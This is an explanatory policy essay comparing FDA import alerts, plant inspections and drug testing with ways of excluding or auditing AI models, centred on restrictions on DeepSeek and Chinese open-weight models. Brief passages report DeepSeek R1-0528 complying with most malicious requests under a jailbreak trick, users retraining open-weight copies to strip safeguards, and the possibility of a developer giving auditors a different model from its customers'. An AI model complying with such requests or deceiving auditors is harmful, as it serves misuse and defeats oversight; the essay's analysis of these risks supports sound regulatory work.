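The complaints don't show that the drugs were safe, either. Many patients never report a reaction, and a weak tablet may leave an illness badly controlled, which doctors could blame on the illness itself. The FDA could have learned more by comparing complaint rates for each exempted drug with those for other companies' versions, and by testing samples where the rates differed. It told ProPublica that staff check the database weekly for new reports, but they did not look specifically for patterns among the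 exempted drugs.

### Congress and the FDA since the investigation

In September 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Special Committee on Aging wrote to the FDA about the exemptions (Scott and Gillibrand, 2025). According to ProPublica, they asked for a complete list of the drugs exempted since 2020, with each drug's market share, by mid-October. The market shares would show how many patients relied on each banned plant, and whether the FDA had reserved exemptions for drugs with no ready substitute.

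In an October report, the committee recommended that the FDA test more generic drugs itself and alert hospitals and other large buyers whenever it exempts a product. The health department declined to comment on the report to ProPublica.

In May 2026 the Senate Special Committee on Aging announced that the country's largest drug distributors had confirmed buying and distributing drugs from plants with exemptions. The committee's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Press Nation’s Largest Pharmaceutical Distributors* describes letters asking the companies what they tell their customers and what access they have to FDA inspection records. Scott, the committee's chairman, had introduced a bill in January to put the country of origin on prescription drugs. A pharmacist could learn from such a label that a tablet came from India, but not whether it came from a banned plant.

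The FDA revised import alert 66-40 in July 2025. In the updated text, the grounds for listing a plant include remote reviews of records as well as inspections. That may help the agency list plants faster, but it does not address the agency's reluctance to enforce a ban on a drug that patients need.

### When there is no other supplier

A regulator can threaten to shut out a plant only if it could bear to do so. Suppose that a plant makes a share s of a country's supply of a drug, and that its competitors can quickly raise their output by a fraction g. A complete ban then leaves a shortfall of

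s − g × (1 − s)

If the plant makes 10% of the supply and the others can produce 20% more, they can add 18% of the supply, more than the loss. If it makes 50%, they can add only 10%, leaving patients 40% short. When the other plants can produce 20% more, the regulator can ban a plant without causing a shortage only if that plant makes less than about 17% of the supply.

Intas supplied about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Cisplatin is a cheap chemotherapy drug for lung, bladder, testicular and other cancers. The company halted production at the plant after the inspection in late 2022 that uncovered the acid and the torn records, and the FDA declared a shortage in February 2023. In a National Comprehensive Cancer Network survey that May, 70% of responding cancer centres were short of cisplatin, and 93% were short of carboplatin, a related drug that doctors often use instead.

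The cisplatin shortage shows what the FDA had reason to fear from an import ban, although no import alert was in force when the shortage began. Intas's competitors would have had to double their output to replace its supply. In June 2023 the FDA allowed temporary imports from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer whose cisplatin it had not approved for sale in the United States. That was close to the alternative Woodcock had described as worse than an exemption. The shortage lasted about 16 months, until June 2024. It helps explain why the agency attached more than 50 exemptions when it banned imports from Intas's plants in 2023.

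Many other drugs are in a similar position. Rechenberg (2025), a Senate witness from a group that wants to bring manufacturing back to the United States, cited a government analysis of nearly 1,840 drugs in 2022, in which 43% had only one approved manufacturer. Some of those must be patented drugs, which usually have a single maker, but she also cited FDA data from 2020 showing that about 40% of generic drug markets had only one manufacturer.

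Exemptions reduce L, the loss in the deterrence condition. If exempted drugs bring in two-thirds of the hypothetical plant's $15 million in American sales, the plant loses $5 million in sales and spends $5 million on repairs, for a total loss of $10 million instead of $20 million. Paying for outside reviewers raises the loss somewhat. But the penalty is still lightest for the plants that patients depend on most, where bad manufacturing could do the most harm. A large company may also be able to withstand a complete ban on one plant. Halol's American supplies made up 3% of Sun's annual sales, according to Citeline's *Sun Grapples With Impact Of Halol FDA Import Alert*.

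The FDA helped create this dependence. It has granted Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs since the late 2000s, while inspectors were reporting violations at the company's plants. Woodcock said the agency knew which factories performed badly but feared companies would sue if it refused them new products because of their past performance. William Hubbard, a former deputy commissioner, thought a rational system would have stopped approving their drugs. Refusing a new product takes no medicine away from current patients, so the FDA can do this even when a supplier is indispensable. It suspended approvals at Halol in 2019, but the plant still failed its next inspection.

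Dependence on a banned plant can also shrink after the ban. The FDA withdraws an exemption once it no longer expects a shortage, and Halol's exemptions fell from 14 to five in two and a half years. Reducing dependence faster would probably require somebody to pay for a second supplier, because the FDA cannot order a company to make an unprofitable drug. The Senate committee suggested that federal agencies, which together buy more medicines than anyone else in the country, give preference to American manufacturers. Their drugs would cost more, but the FDA could then enforce more of its bans with less risk of shortages.

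An AI developer could become indispensable in the same way if hospitals or government offices built their software around its models. Replacing it might be quicker than replacing a cisplatin plant, since a competitor with spare computing power can take on new customers without building a sterile production line. But customers would have to retest their software with a new model, and competitors might not have enough chips to serve everyone at once. To avoid having to exempt the developer from a penalty, a regulator could ask important users to keep another developer's model tested and ready.

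## Keeping a foreign AI model out of a market

Border staff can stop a banned drug because it arrives in shipments that importers have to declare. An AI model reaches its users over the internet, often without a sale, so a government that wants to keep one out has to give orders to the companies that distribute it. Those companies can restrict access to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers much more effectively than access to an open-weight model, because anyone can copy an open-weight model's files.

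### Where a state can act

| Point of control | Who has to obey | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | Apple and Google | Uses the website, or installs the app from elsewhere |
| Internet access | Internet providers | Connects through another country |
| Cloud hosting | Cloud companies and sites that store model files | Rents a server abroad, or runs a copy at home |
| Payment | Banks and card companies | Uses a free version, or pays a foreign reseller |
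| Government purchasing | Agencies and their contractors | Uses a private phone, at some risk to their job |
| Products built on the model | The companies that sell them | Buys from a seller who hides the model's origin |

Apple and Google supply most phone apps outside China, so a government can stop most new downloads of an app overnight by ordering the two companies to remove it. But existing users keep the copy on their phones, and the developer's website still works.

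A government can also order internet providers to block the website. China does this on a large scale, and its 2023 rules on generative AI let the regulator have foreign services blocked for violations. Determined users get round such blocks quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. Some of the programmers may have recovered by learning to manage without ChatGPT.

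Cloud companies are a better point of control for large users, because the most capable models need expensive servers that most businesses rent. A state could forbid its cloud companies to run a listed model and forbid sites such as Hugging Face to distribute the files. US courts might block such bans. The emergency powers that presidents use for sanctions do not cover "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok partly for that reason. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too.

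Banks can block subscription payments for a foreign model, but this has no effect on a free one. Government purchasing is the easiest to control, since a state can decide what its own agencies buy without needing any power over private citizens. That is probably why so many bans on foreign models start there.

A company that builds a foreign model into its products is easier to punish than the model's developer, because the company has offices and customers in the country. But the regulator first has to find out which model the product uses. 凤凰网科技 reports that the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models. A model's nationality can also be hard to determine. DeepSeek has published models that it made by retraining Llama, from the American company Meta, and a ban on Chinese models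 would have to specify whether those count.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's free chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart on 27 January 2025. Governments began to restrict it within days.

| Place | Date | What the government restricted | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Processing of Italians' data | Privacy |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Use by public bodies | National security |
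| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Use on state devices | Security |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Use on federal government devices | National security |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | New downloads of the app | Privacy |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Nothing directly; a regulator reported the app to Apple and Google | Privacy |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Use in public administration | Cybersecurity |
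| United States | 24 July 2026 | Use by federal civilian agencies | National security |

DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italy's app stores a day before the privacy authority issued its order. The company had rejected the Italian authority's questions but was more accommodating in South Korea, where it admitted paying too little attention to the country's privacy law, appointed a local representative and agreed to suspend new downloads. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies abroad without consent. DeepSeek stopped transferring the prompts and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April. During the ten-week suspension, people who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use DeepSeek through its website.

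In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China comply with European law or to withdraw its apps. When it did neither, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The stores must consider such a report, but they decide whether to remove the app, so the commissioner was relying on two American companies to enforce European law.

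Bans on government devices were more common. South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia imposed bans, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a state order that also barred anyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks.

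In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order became public only in October. The department acted under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, and the defence and intelligence authorities decide for their own. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

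Officials have considered going further. In July 2026 they were discussing purchasing rules and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to a foreign company. Listing would hurt a developer that needed American chips, but it might not stop Americans from downloading the developer's model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the department had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that it had copied American models.

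### Bans that do not concern safety practices

None of these restrictions appears to rest on a finding about how DeepSeek tests its models or prevents their misuse. Homeland Security's reasons were that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where authorities can demand data from companies, that the service collects personal information, and that the models might contain malware. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, points out that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

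The closest thing to a safety case came from Italy's competition authority. In June 2025 it began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The case concerned the product's labeling, and the authority closed it without a ban after the company promised better warnings.

The American government did have evidence about safety. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center ran the published weights on its own computers. The risks that Bot Mutiny quotes from the order do not include this result.

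The grounds for a ban determine what the developer has to fix. An import alert for breaches of good manufacturing practice gives a drug plant a reason to repair its production. DeepSeek could answer most of Homeland Security's objections by moving its servers and its company out of China, without testing any models. If an agency ran the weights on its own computers, it would not need to send data to China, and malware would be the main remaining objection. The European Commission, by contrast, could order a model withdrawn under the AI Act on safety grounds.

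### Copies that nobody can recall

A bad batch of tablets eventually runs out or expires, but model weights don't. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model can correct it for everyone at once if the model runs only on its own servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can release a better version but can't make anyone delete the old one. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

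Blocking the developer's service may therefore do little to reduce the use of its model. Suppose that a share u of the model's use in a country goes through the developer's own service, and the rest runs on copies. If a fraction k of the blocked use moves to copies, the share of the original use that remains is

1 − u × (1 − k)

If 40% of the model's use in the country went through the developer and half of that moved to copies, the developer would lose all its sales there, but the public's exposure to the model would fall by only a fifth. If the developer had no sales there, it would lose nothing, and the use of its model would not change.

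A privacy regulator might welcome the move to copies, since a copy on an Italian server need not send anything to China. But the move is a setback for a safety regulator, because a developer can watch for people trying to misuse its own service and close their accounts, while nobody has to do that for a private copy.

### How far companies rely on Chinese models

The most detailed figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which draws on a September survey of almost 400 decision-makers at American companies. Chinese models received 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Kimi received 61%, DeepSeek 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%. Llama, the most popular American open-weight model, received 7%.

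That sounds like heavy dependence, but open-weight models received only 4% of all the money that these companies spent on models. The Chinese share of the total was therefore about

0.89 × 4% ≈ 3.6%

Spending understates how much companies use open-weight models, however, because these models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with $0.70 for closed models. Open-weight models handled 19% of the tokens, up from 11% a year earlier. If Chinese models had the same 89% share of those tokens, they processed about 17% of the text that American companies put through AI.

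These figures are rough. Menlo combined the survey with other data, and perhaps only a few dozen of the 400 respondents spend much on open-weight models. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models. But the figures are consistent with each other, since at those prices a 19% share of tokens is about 4% of spending.

Payment data suggest that few businesses use open-weight models, but that those that do spend heavily on AI. Among customers of Ramp, which handles company expenses, 6.1% of those that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for platforms serving open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). In June the median business in this group spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American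 AI Labs* finds no sign that these businesses are replacing OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's count misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

Chinese models look much stronger on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. 吕 (2026) reports in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that by 1 November they had processed more tokens there than American models for 27 straight weeks. Developers there can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most companies do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the shift, which is that most office work doesn't need the smartest model available.

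Menlo and Ramp both describe American businesses. European companies can download the same files, but OpenRouter's worldwide totals don't show how many do.

### American substitutes and the case for exemptions

Homeland Security's order already allows exceptions, much as the FDA exempts drugs in short supply from import alerts. An agency can ask to keep a DeepSeek product if removing it would affect a critical function, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, approves or refuses each request in writing.

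The argument from shortage should be weaker for open-weight models than for medicines such as cisplatin. A company that runs Kimi on American servers can load any substitute that is good enough onto the same chips, and there is no limit on the number of copies.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It is an open-weight model for programming and office tasks that customers can use through Amazon's cloud or download from Hugging Face, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with K3.1 Pro, the latest Kimi model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

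| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 (French) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's private programming test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |

Kimi did better on eight of the nine public tests, sometimes by a wide margin. Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests. Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training, but they come from Amazon's own businesses, so another company should probably give more weight to the public tests. On the private programming test, Ergo cost $1.41 a task and Kimi $1.58. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) adds that buyers have to weigh Ergo's licence terms as well as its performance.

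A company that uses Kimi to summarise documents or write routine code could therefore switch without paying much more, and a regulator would have little reason to exempt it. A company that needs Kimi's performance on harder work could buy a closed American model, usually at a higher price. European companies that want a European open-weight model would give up more performance, judging by Mistral's scores.

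A company that has retrained a Chinese model for its own product, as Cursor did, has the strongest claim to an exemption, because it would have to repeat the training on a different model and test the result again. A regulator could give such companies a fixed period to switch. This would be easier to defend than the FDA's open-ended exemptions, because the companies can do the work themselves instead of waiting for a competitor to build a factory.

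Popularity may protect a product even when nobody needs it. A 2024 US law barred app stores from distributing TikTok, and hosting companies from supporting it, unless its Chinese owner sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app. Apple and Google removed it in January 2025 but restored it less than four weeks later, after the Trump administration assured them it would not penalise them. A president might also decline to enforce a ban on a chatbot with that many users.

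A model's home country could also cut off the supply to companies abroad. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Such a rule could deprive foreign users of new versions, though they would keep the files they already had.

### Pressure on developers and the move to copies

People who favour exclusion can point to concessions it has won from developers. OpenAI got back into Italy in April 2023 by giving users more information and a way to keep their conversations out of training. DeepSeek changed how it handles data to get back into South Korea's app stores. Both companies wanted the public to use their own services, so they stood to lose users if they remained shut out.

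But those regulators asked for fairly little. A privacy notice requires only some work by lawyers, while a serious safety standard might delay every release by months and require the developer to open its records to foreigners. DeepSeek's behaviour in South Korea is therefore weak evidence that it would accept an AI audit to stay in a market. Moonshot may have more reason to accept one, since Americans spend more on its models than on any other developer's open-weight models, although some of that money goes to the companies that host them.

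Opponents expect exclusion to hurt the excluding country more than the developer. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who predict that Americans will pay more for AI and that Chinese models will keep their global reach. The newspaper has an obvious interest, and Ergo weakens the prediction about costs. The prediction about reach is harder to dispute, because a ban in one country leaves the model files available everywhere else.

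A regulator could discourage businesses from switching to unaudited copies by approving particular versions of a model instead of banning its developer. It would publish cryptographic fingerprints of the weights that had passed an audit and allow cloud companies to run only those versions. A business could then use Kimi on an American server in a version that auditors had tested, though the auditors probably would not have seen Moonshot's training records.

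This would work much like the FDA's "green list" of ingredient suppliers, and it would also be vulnerable to false labelling. Retraining an approved model changes its fingerprint, so the regulator would have to let customers declare which model they started from, and some would lie.

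## Plant inspection compared with product testing

The FDA mostly judges the factory and infers from it whether the drugs are sound. A regulator that approved particular versions of an AI model would be judging the product itself. An AI auditor with few staff has to choose between studying how a developer works and testing what it releases, and the drug evidence gives some idea of how reliable the FDA's inference is.

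### Inspection results and later recalls

The most direct evidence concerns medical devices, whose makers the FDA also inspects. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah compared seven years of inspection results with the recalls that followed and found that the results reliably predicted recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

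The prediction became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to a plant, perhaps because familiarity makes people less alert. INFORMS, which published the study, estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a 20% reduction. An AI auditing body with only two or three specialists in each threat would struggle to rotate them.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because the company has some say in whether to recall a product, and an inspection can prompt a recall by uncovering a fault. Some of the link between inspection results and recalls may therefore reflect faults that inspectors found during the visit. Finding those faults is useful, but it does not show that inspections predict later problems.

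### Adverse events and the place of manufacture

The largest comparison for drugs is *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by In Joon Noh and four colleagues. The FDA does not reveal which plant makes which generic drug, so the researchers worked it out from a public database of drug labels that contains plant identifiers. They then used FDA approval numbers to link each drug to reports in the agency's adverse event database.

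The researchers compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. Of the 2,443 drugs in the sample, 1,284 came from emerging economies, mainly India, and 1,159 from advanced economies, mainly the United States, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. The researchers counted only reports of the most serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability and death.

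After adjusting for sales volume and other factors, the researchers found 54% more of these reports for drugs from emerging economies. A news release from the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers works, gives the same figure for drugs made in India compared with those made in the United States. The two comparisons differ little because Indian plants made 93% of the emerging-economy drugs. The whole gap came from drugs that had been on the market for years.

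Matching removes differences in how companies designed the drugs but leaves every other difference between the two groups of manufacturers. Indian plants usually had advance notice of inspections, while American ones usually did not. Indian plants may also have been under more pressure to cut costs. The study cannot separate these causes, so it does not show that ending advance notice would close the gap.

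Advance notice alone cannot explain why only the older drugs did worse, because plants got the same warning whether they made old drugs or new ones. Price pressure fits better, because competition lowers the price of a generic over time. *Prescription for Trouble*, Ball's (2025) Senate testimony, describes a "race to the bottom" in which buyers cannot see quality and choose the cheapest version. Both causes could also contribute, if low prices lead a plant to cut corners and weeks of warning let it hide the results.

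Differences in reporting are harder to rule out. Manufacturers forward many of the complaints in the FDA's database, and some are more diligent than others. Until 2005 the Indian company Ranbaxy had no functioning patient-safety department, and complaints piled up in boxes without reaching the FDA, according to an article by Katherine Eban that Knight Science Journalism quotes. A company like that looks safer in the data than it is. If American companies were the less diligent ones, the data would instead exaggerate the gap.

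Ball, a co-author of the study, replies that flaws in the data should be random, and that random flaws would have hidden a difference rather than created one. He is right about random flaws, but a habit shared by most companies in one country is not random, and neither is a difference in the patients who get the cheapest drugs.

### The industry's reply

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large companies, rejected the study. According to Deccan Herald, it argued that adverse event reports cannot prove causation and do not show how many people took each drug. It also pointed out that regulators from Europe, Britain, Australia, Brazil and Canada inspect many of the same plants.

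The objection about causation is correct. AAM (2026), the American generic makers' association, adds that the FDA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The complaint about missing patient numbers is weaker, because the researchers adjusted for sales.

The alliance also offered inspection results as evidence of quality. The share of inspections of Indian companies that ended in OAI fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. The FDA's own figure for inspections in India in fiscal 2025 was higher, at 17.9%. In any case, a better inspection record cannot show whether plants that satisfy inspectors make equally good drugs, which is the study's question.

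### Compliance between visits

Even a reliable inspection shows a plant's condition only on the days of the visit. Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023) studied inspections from 2012 to 2022 in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*. Eglovitch (2023) reports in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* that the longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the worse its compliance was when inspectors returned.

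This could mean that plants let standards slip when nobody inspects them, but it could also be partly due to which plants the FDA chose. During the pandemic the agency concentrated on suspicious plants, and those it inspected were nearly twice as likely to have a record of problems as those it skipped. In normal years the selection works the other way, because the agency waits longest to inspect low-risk plants, which should have the fewest problems. The researchers measured compliance with the rules, not the quality of the drugs.

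The same difficulty affects a newer result. Ball told the Senate about a working paper that compares plants' results on unannounced visits, made during the FDA's pilot in India, with the same plants' results on earlier, announced ones. The odds of an OAI result were nearly 250% higher without notice. If 9% of announced visits ended in OAI, about 26% of unannounced ones would, a far bigger rise than the 60% Eban reported for the 2014–15 programme.

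Comparing each plant with itself removes the objection that inspectors chose worse plants for surprise visits. But the pilot began in March 2022, after two years in which the FDA had barely visited India, and the FDA sent inspectors in pairs. The longer gap between inspections and the second inspector would both raise the number of problems found. The true effect of surprise is therefore probably smaller than 250%, though it is unlikely to be zero.

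### Ranbaxy and Dinesh Thakur

A Ranbaxy executive, Dinesh Thakur, told the FDA about the company's fraud more than eight years before inspectors on a surprise visit caught its workers forging records. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) begins the story in August 2004, when Thakur's boss, Rajinder Kumar, called him to a meeting. Thakur then led an internal investigation of the company's data.

He found that Ranbaxy's scientists had used cheaper ingredients than they should have and manipulated tests. They had also bought brand-name drugs and used them in place of the company's own generics to win approval, according to Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013). In late 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board that the company had falsified data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries.

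The company did not disclose its misconduct. Thakur resigned and contacted the FDA in 2005, according to MPR News' *'Bottle of Lies' exposes the dark side of the generic-drug boom* (2019). The FDA blocked more than 30 of Ranbaxy's generics in September 2008. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty to seven felonies, admitting that it had sold adulterated drugs from two Indian plants and lied to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the official notice, HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

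About $49 million went to Thakur, who had sued on the government's behalf. His lawyer called him "the original source" of the information behind the government's earlier actions (Associated Press, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*, 2013). The lawyer had reason to favor his client, but the size of the payment supports his claim.

Inspectors who came on an agreed date and read Ranbaxy's records would have been reading forgeries. Laboratory tests on samples the company supplied might also have missed the fraud, since a company can pass by submitting a competitor's tablets as its own. Buying the tablets from a pharmacy would have prevented that substitution. Testing an AI model through an ordinary customer account similarly guards against a developer giving auditors a different model from the one its customers use.

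### The eye drops of 2022–23

In the eye-drop case, the warning came from hospitals. From May 2022, patients in the United States developed infections with a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that resisted almost every antibiotic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 81 patients in 18 states. Fourteen lost vision, four had an eye removed and four died.

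Investigators asked the patients what they had used and traced the outbreak to artificial tears from Global Pharma Healthcare, a company in southern India. Artificial tears are sold without a prescription and need no individual approval, so the FDA had not done a preapproval inspection, and it had never visited the plant. The FDA put the company on import alert on 20 January 2023, after the company responded inadequately to a records request. The drops were recalled in early February. Inspectors reached the plant on 20 February, nine months after the first infections, and found that the company could not show that its process made the drops sterile.

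Inspectors found the faults as soon as they visited the plant, and the faults were the kind they look for, so this case does not show that inspection fails as a method. A laboratory that bought a few bottles and checked them for bacteria might also have caught the problem early. The FDA had done neither before the outbreak, which might have gone on longer if the strain had been common, since doctors would have had less reason to connect patients in different states.

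In Fuqua School of Business' *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections of Foreign Drug*, David Ridley, one of Cuddy's co-authors, mentioned the four deaths when he called for more foreign inspections. But he did not think inspections would be enough, and he called testing one of the best ways to hold manufacturers to account.

### Buying drugs and testing them

Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, has tested drugs on a fairly large scale for a US military project. Its co-founder described the results to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in June 2026 (Clark-Joseph 2026, in *Poisoned Pills*). The laboratory bought 25 essential medicines from wholesalers and tested them for carcinogens, toxic elements such as lead, and bacterial toxins. It also checked the dose of each drug and how fast it dissolved. A panel of experts rated each supplier's version of each drug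 green, yellow or red.

Of 359 versions, 72% were green and 15% were red. Results varied widely from drug to drug, as these figures from an earlier stage of the project show.

| Drug | Versions tested | Green | Yellow | Red | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacrolimus (prevents organ rejection) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Dissolves too fast |
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) | 19 | 11 | 3 | 5 | Lead, arsenic, lithium |
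| Bupropion (depression) | 26 | 17 | 4 | 5 | Dissolves too fast |
| Metformin (diabetes) | 30 | 20 | 7 | 3 | A solvent, dimethylformamide |
| Magnesium sulfate | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |

Clark-Joseph told the senators that the FDA had received complaints about one generic tacrolimus for 11 years before a clinical study showed that it was not equivalent to the brand. Valisure's chemists had effectively reached the same conclusion in weeks. Clark-Joseph also reported no correlation between price and quality. That seems to conflict with the idea that low prices cause bad drugs, though a market can push every company to cut costs without making the cheapest version the worst.

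A red rating does not mean that a drug is illegal. According to the project summary, the scores are not meant to measure clinical effectiveness or compliance with FDA rules. Valisure has a commercial interest because it sells testing, and Clark-Joseph asked the committee to support a bill that would build such scores into military purchasing. However, other laboratories confirmed the red results. Comparing the scores with the FDA's inspection results for each plant would directly test whether a bad inspection means a bad drug.

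Europe has organised official drug testing since the 1990s through a network of public laboratories, which can sample a medicine at any point in its life cycle. In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more drugs itself under a programme called the Enhanced Approach for Sampling and Testing. It will buy drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers and post the test results on its website, according to *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026).

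The FDA has not said how many drugs it will test, how it will choose them or what will happen to a manufacturer whose drug fails. Independent pharmacists do not yet know whether the programme covers prescription drugs, how the agency will set the price or how much notice they will get to prepare samples (NCPA, *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program*, 2026). Notice matters less here than at a factory, because a pharmacist cannot improve the drug in a sealed bottle and the manufacturer need not know that anyone has bought it.

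Test results would do more good if buyers could act on them. In experiments that Ball described to the Senate, consumers and pharmacists who saw only a drug's country of origin strongly preferred American drugs to Indian and Chinese ones. When they also saw a quality rating, they chose a five-star Indian or Chinese drug over a three-star American one. Congress is moving towards the less useful label, country of origin. Roy (2026) reports in *A Clear Watering Down* that by September 2026 senators had removed the requirement for a factory identification code from a drug labelling bill.

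### What a sample can miss

Rare faults escape small samples. If one tablet in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests 100 tablets has a chance of finding at least one bad tablet of only

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

It would have to test about 3,000 tablets to raise the chance to 95%. Sampling works much better for faults that affect a whole batch, such as the wrong dose or a dirty ingredient.

AAM warns about the opposite error, arguing that broad testing of drugs nobody suspects would produce false alarms and draw staff away from real problems. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose 100 of 10,000 products are bad, and a test catches 95% of the bad ones but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. If a second laboratory with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's,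 retests the flagged products, about 90 correct alarms and four false ones remain. Retesting therefore answers most of AAM's objection at a modest cost, as long as nobody publishes a result before the second test.

A laboratory also finds only what it tests for, as the contaminated heparin of 2008 showed. A failed test does not identify the cause, which may be the factory, an ingredient or heat during delivery to the pharmacy. Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann, two doctors whose article Clark-Joseph attached to his testimony, suggest that the FDA use test results to decide which factories to inspect first. This makes sense because tests are cheap enough to use widely and inspectors are better at explaining a failure.

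### A standard for AI auditors

Drug inspectors can usually compare a fault they find with a rule. For the most critical areas of a sterile plant, FDA guidance even gives a numerical limit of 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air. An AI auditor in late 2026 has several documents to work from, but few numerical limits.

The developers' own safety frameworks are the most widely used. METR compared them in 2025 and found that most shared the same basic elements. They differ in their thresholds for dangerous abilities, and each company can change its own.

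The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is closer to an outside standard. Its safety chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers security, the reporting of serious incidents and, with some exceptions, evaluation by outsiders. Developers can follow the code to show compliance with the AI Act, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Under the code, developers define how much risk is acceptable, though they have to justify their answer to the European Commission.

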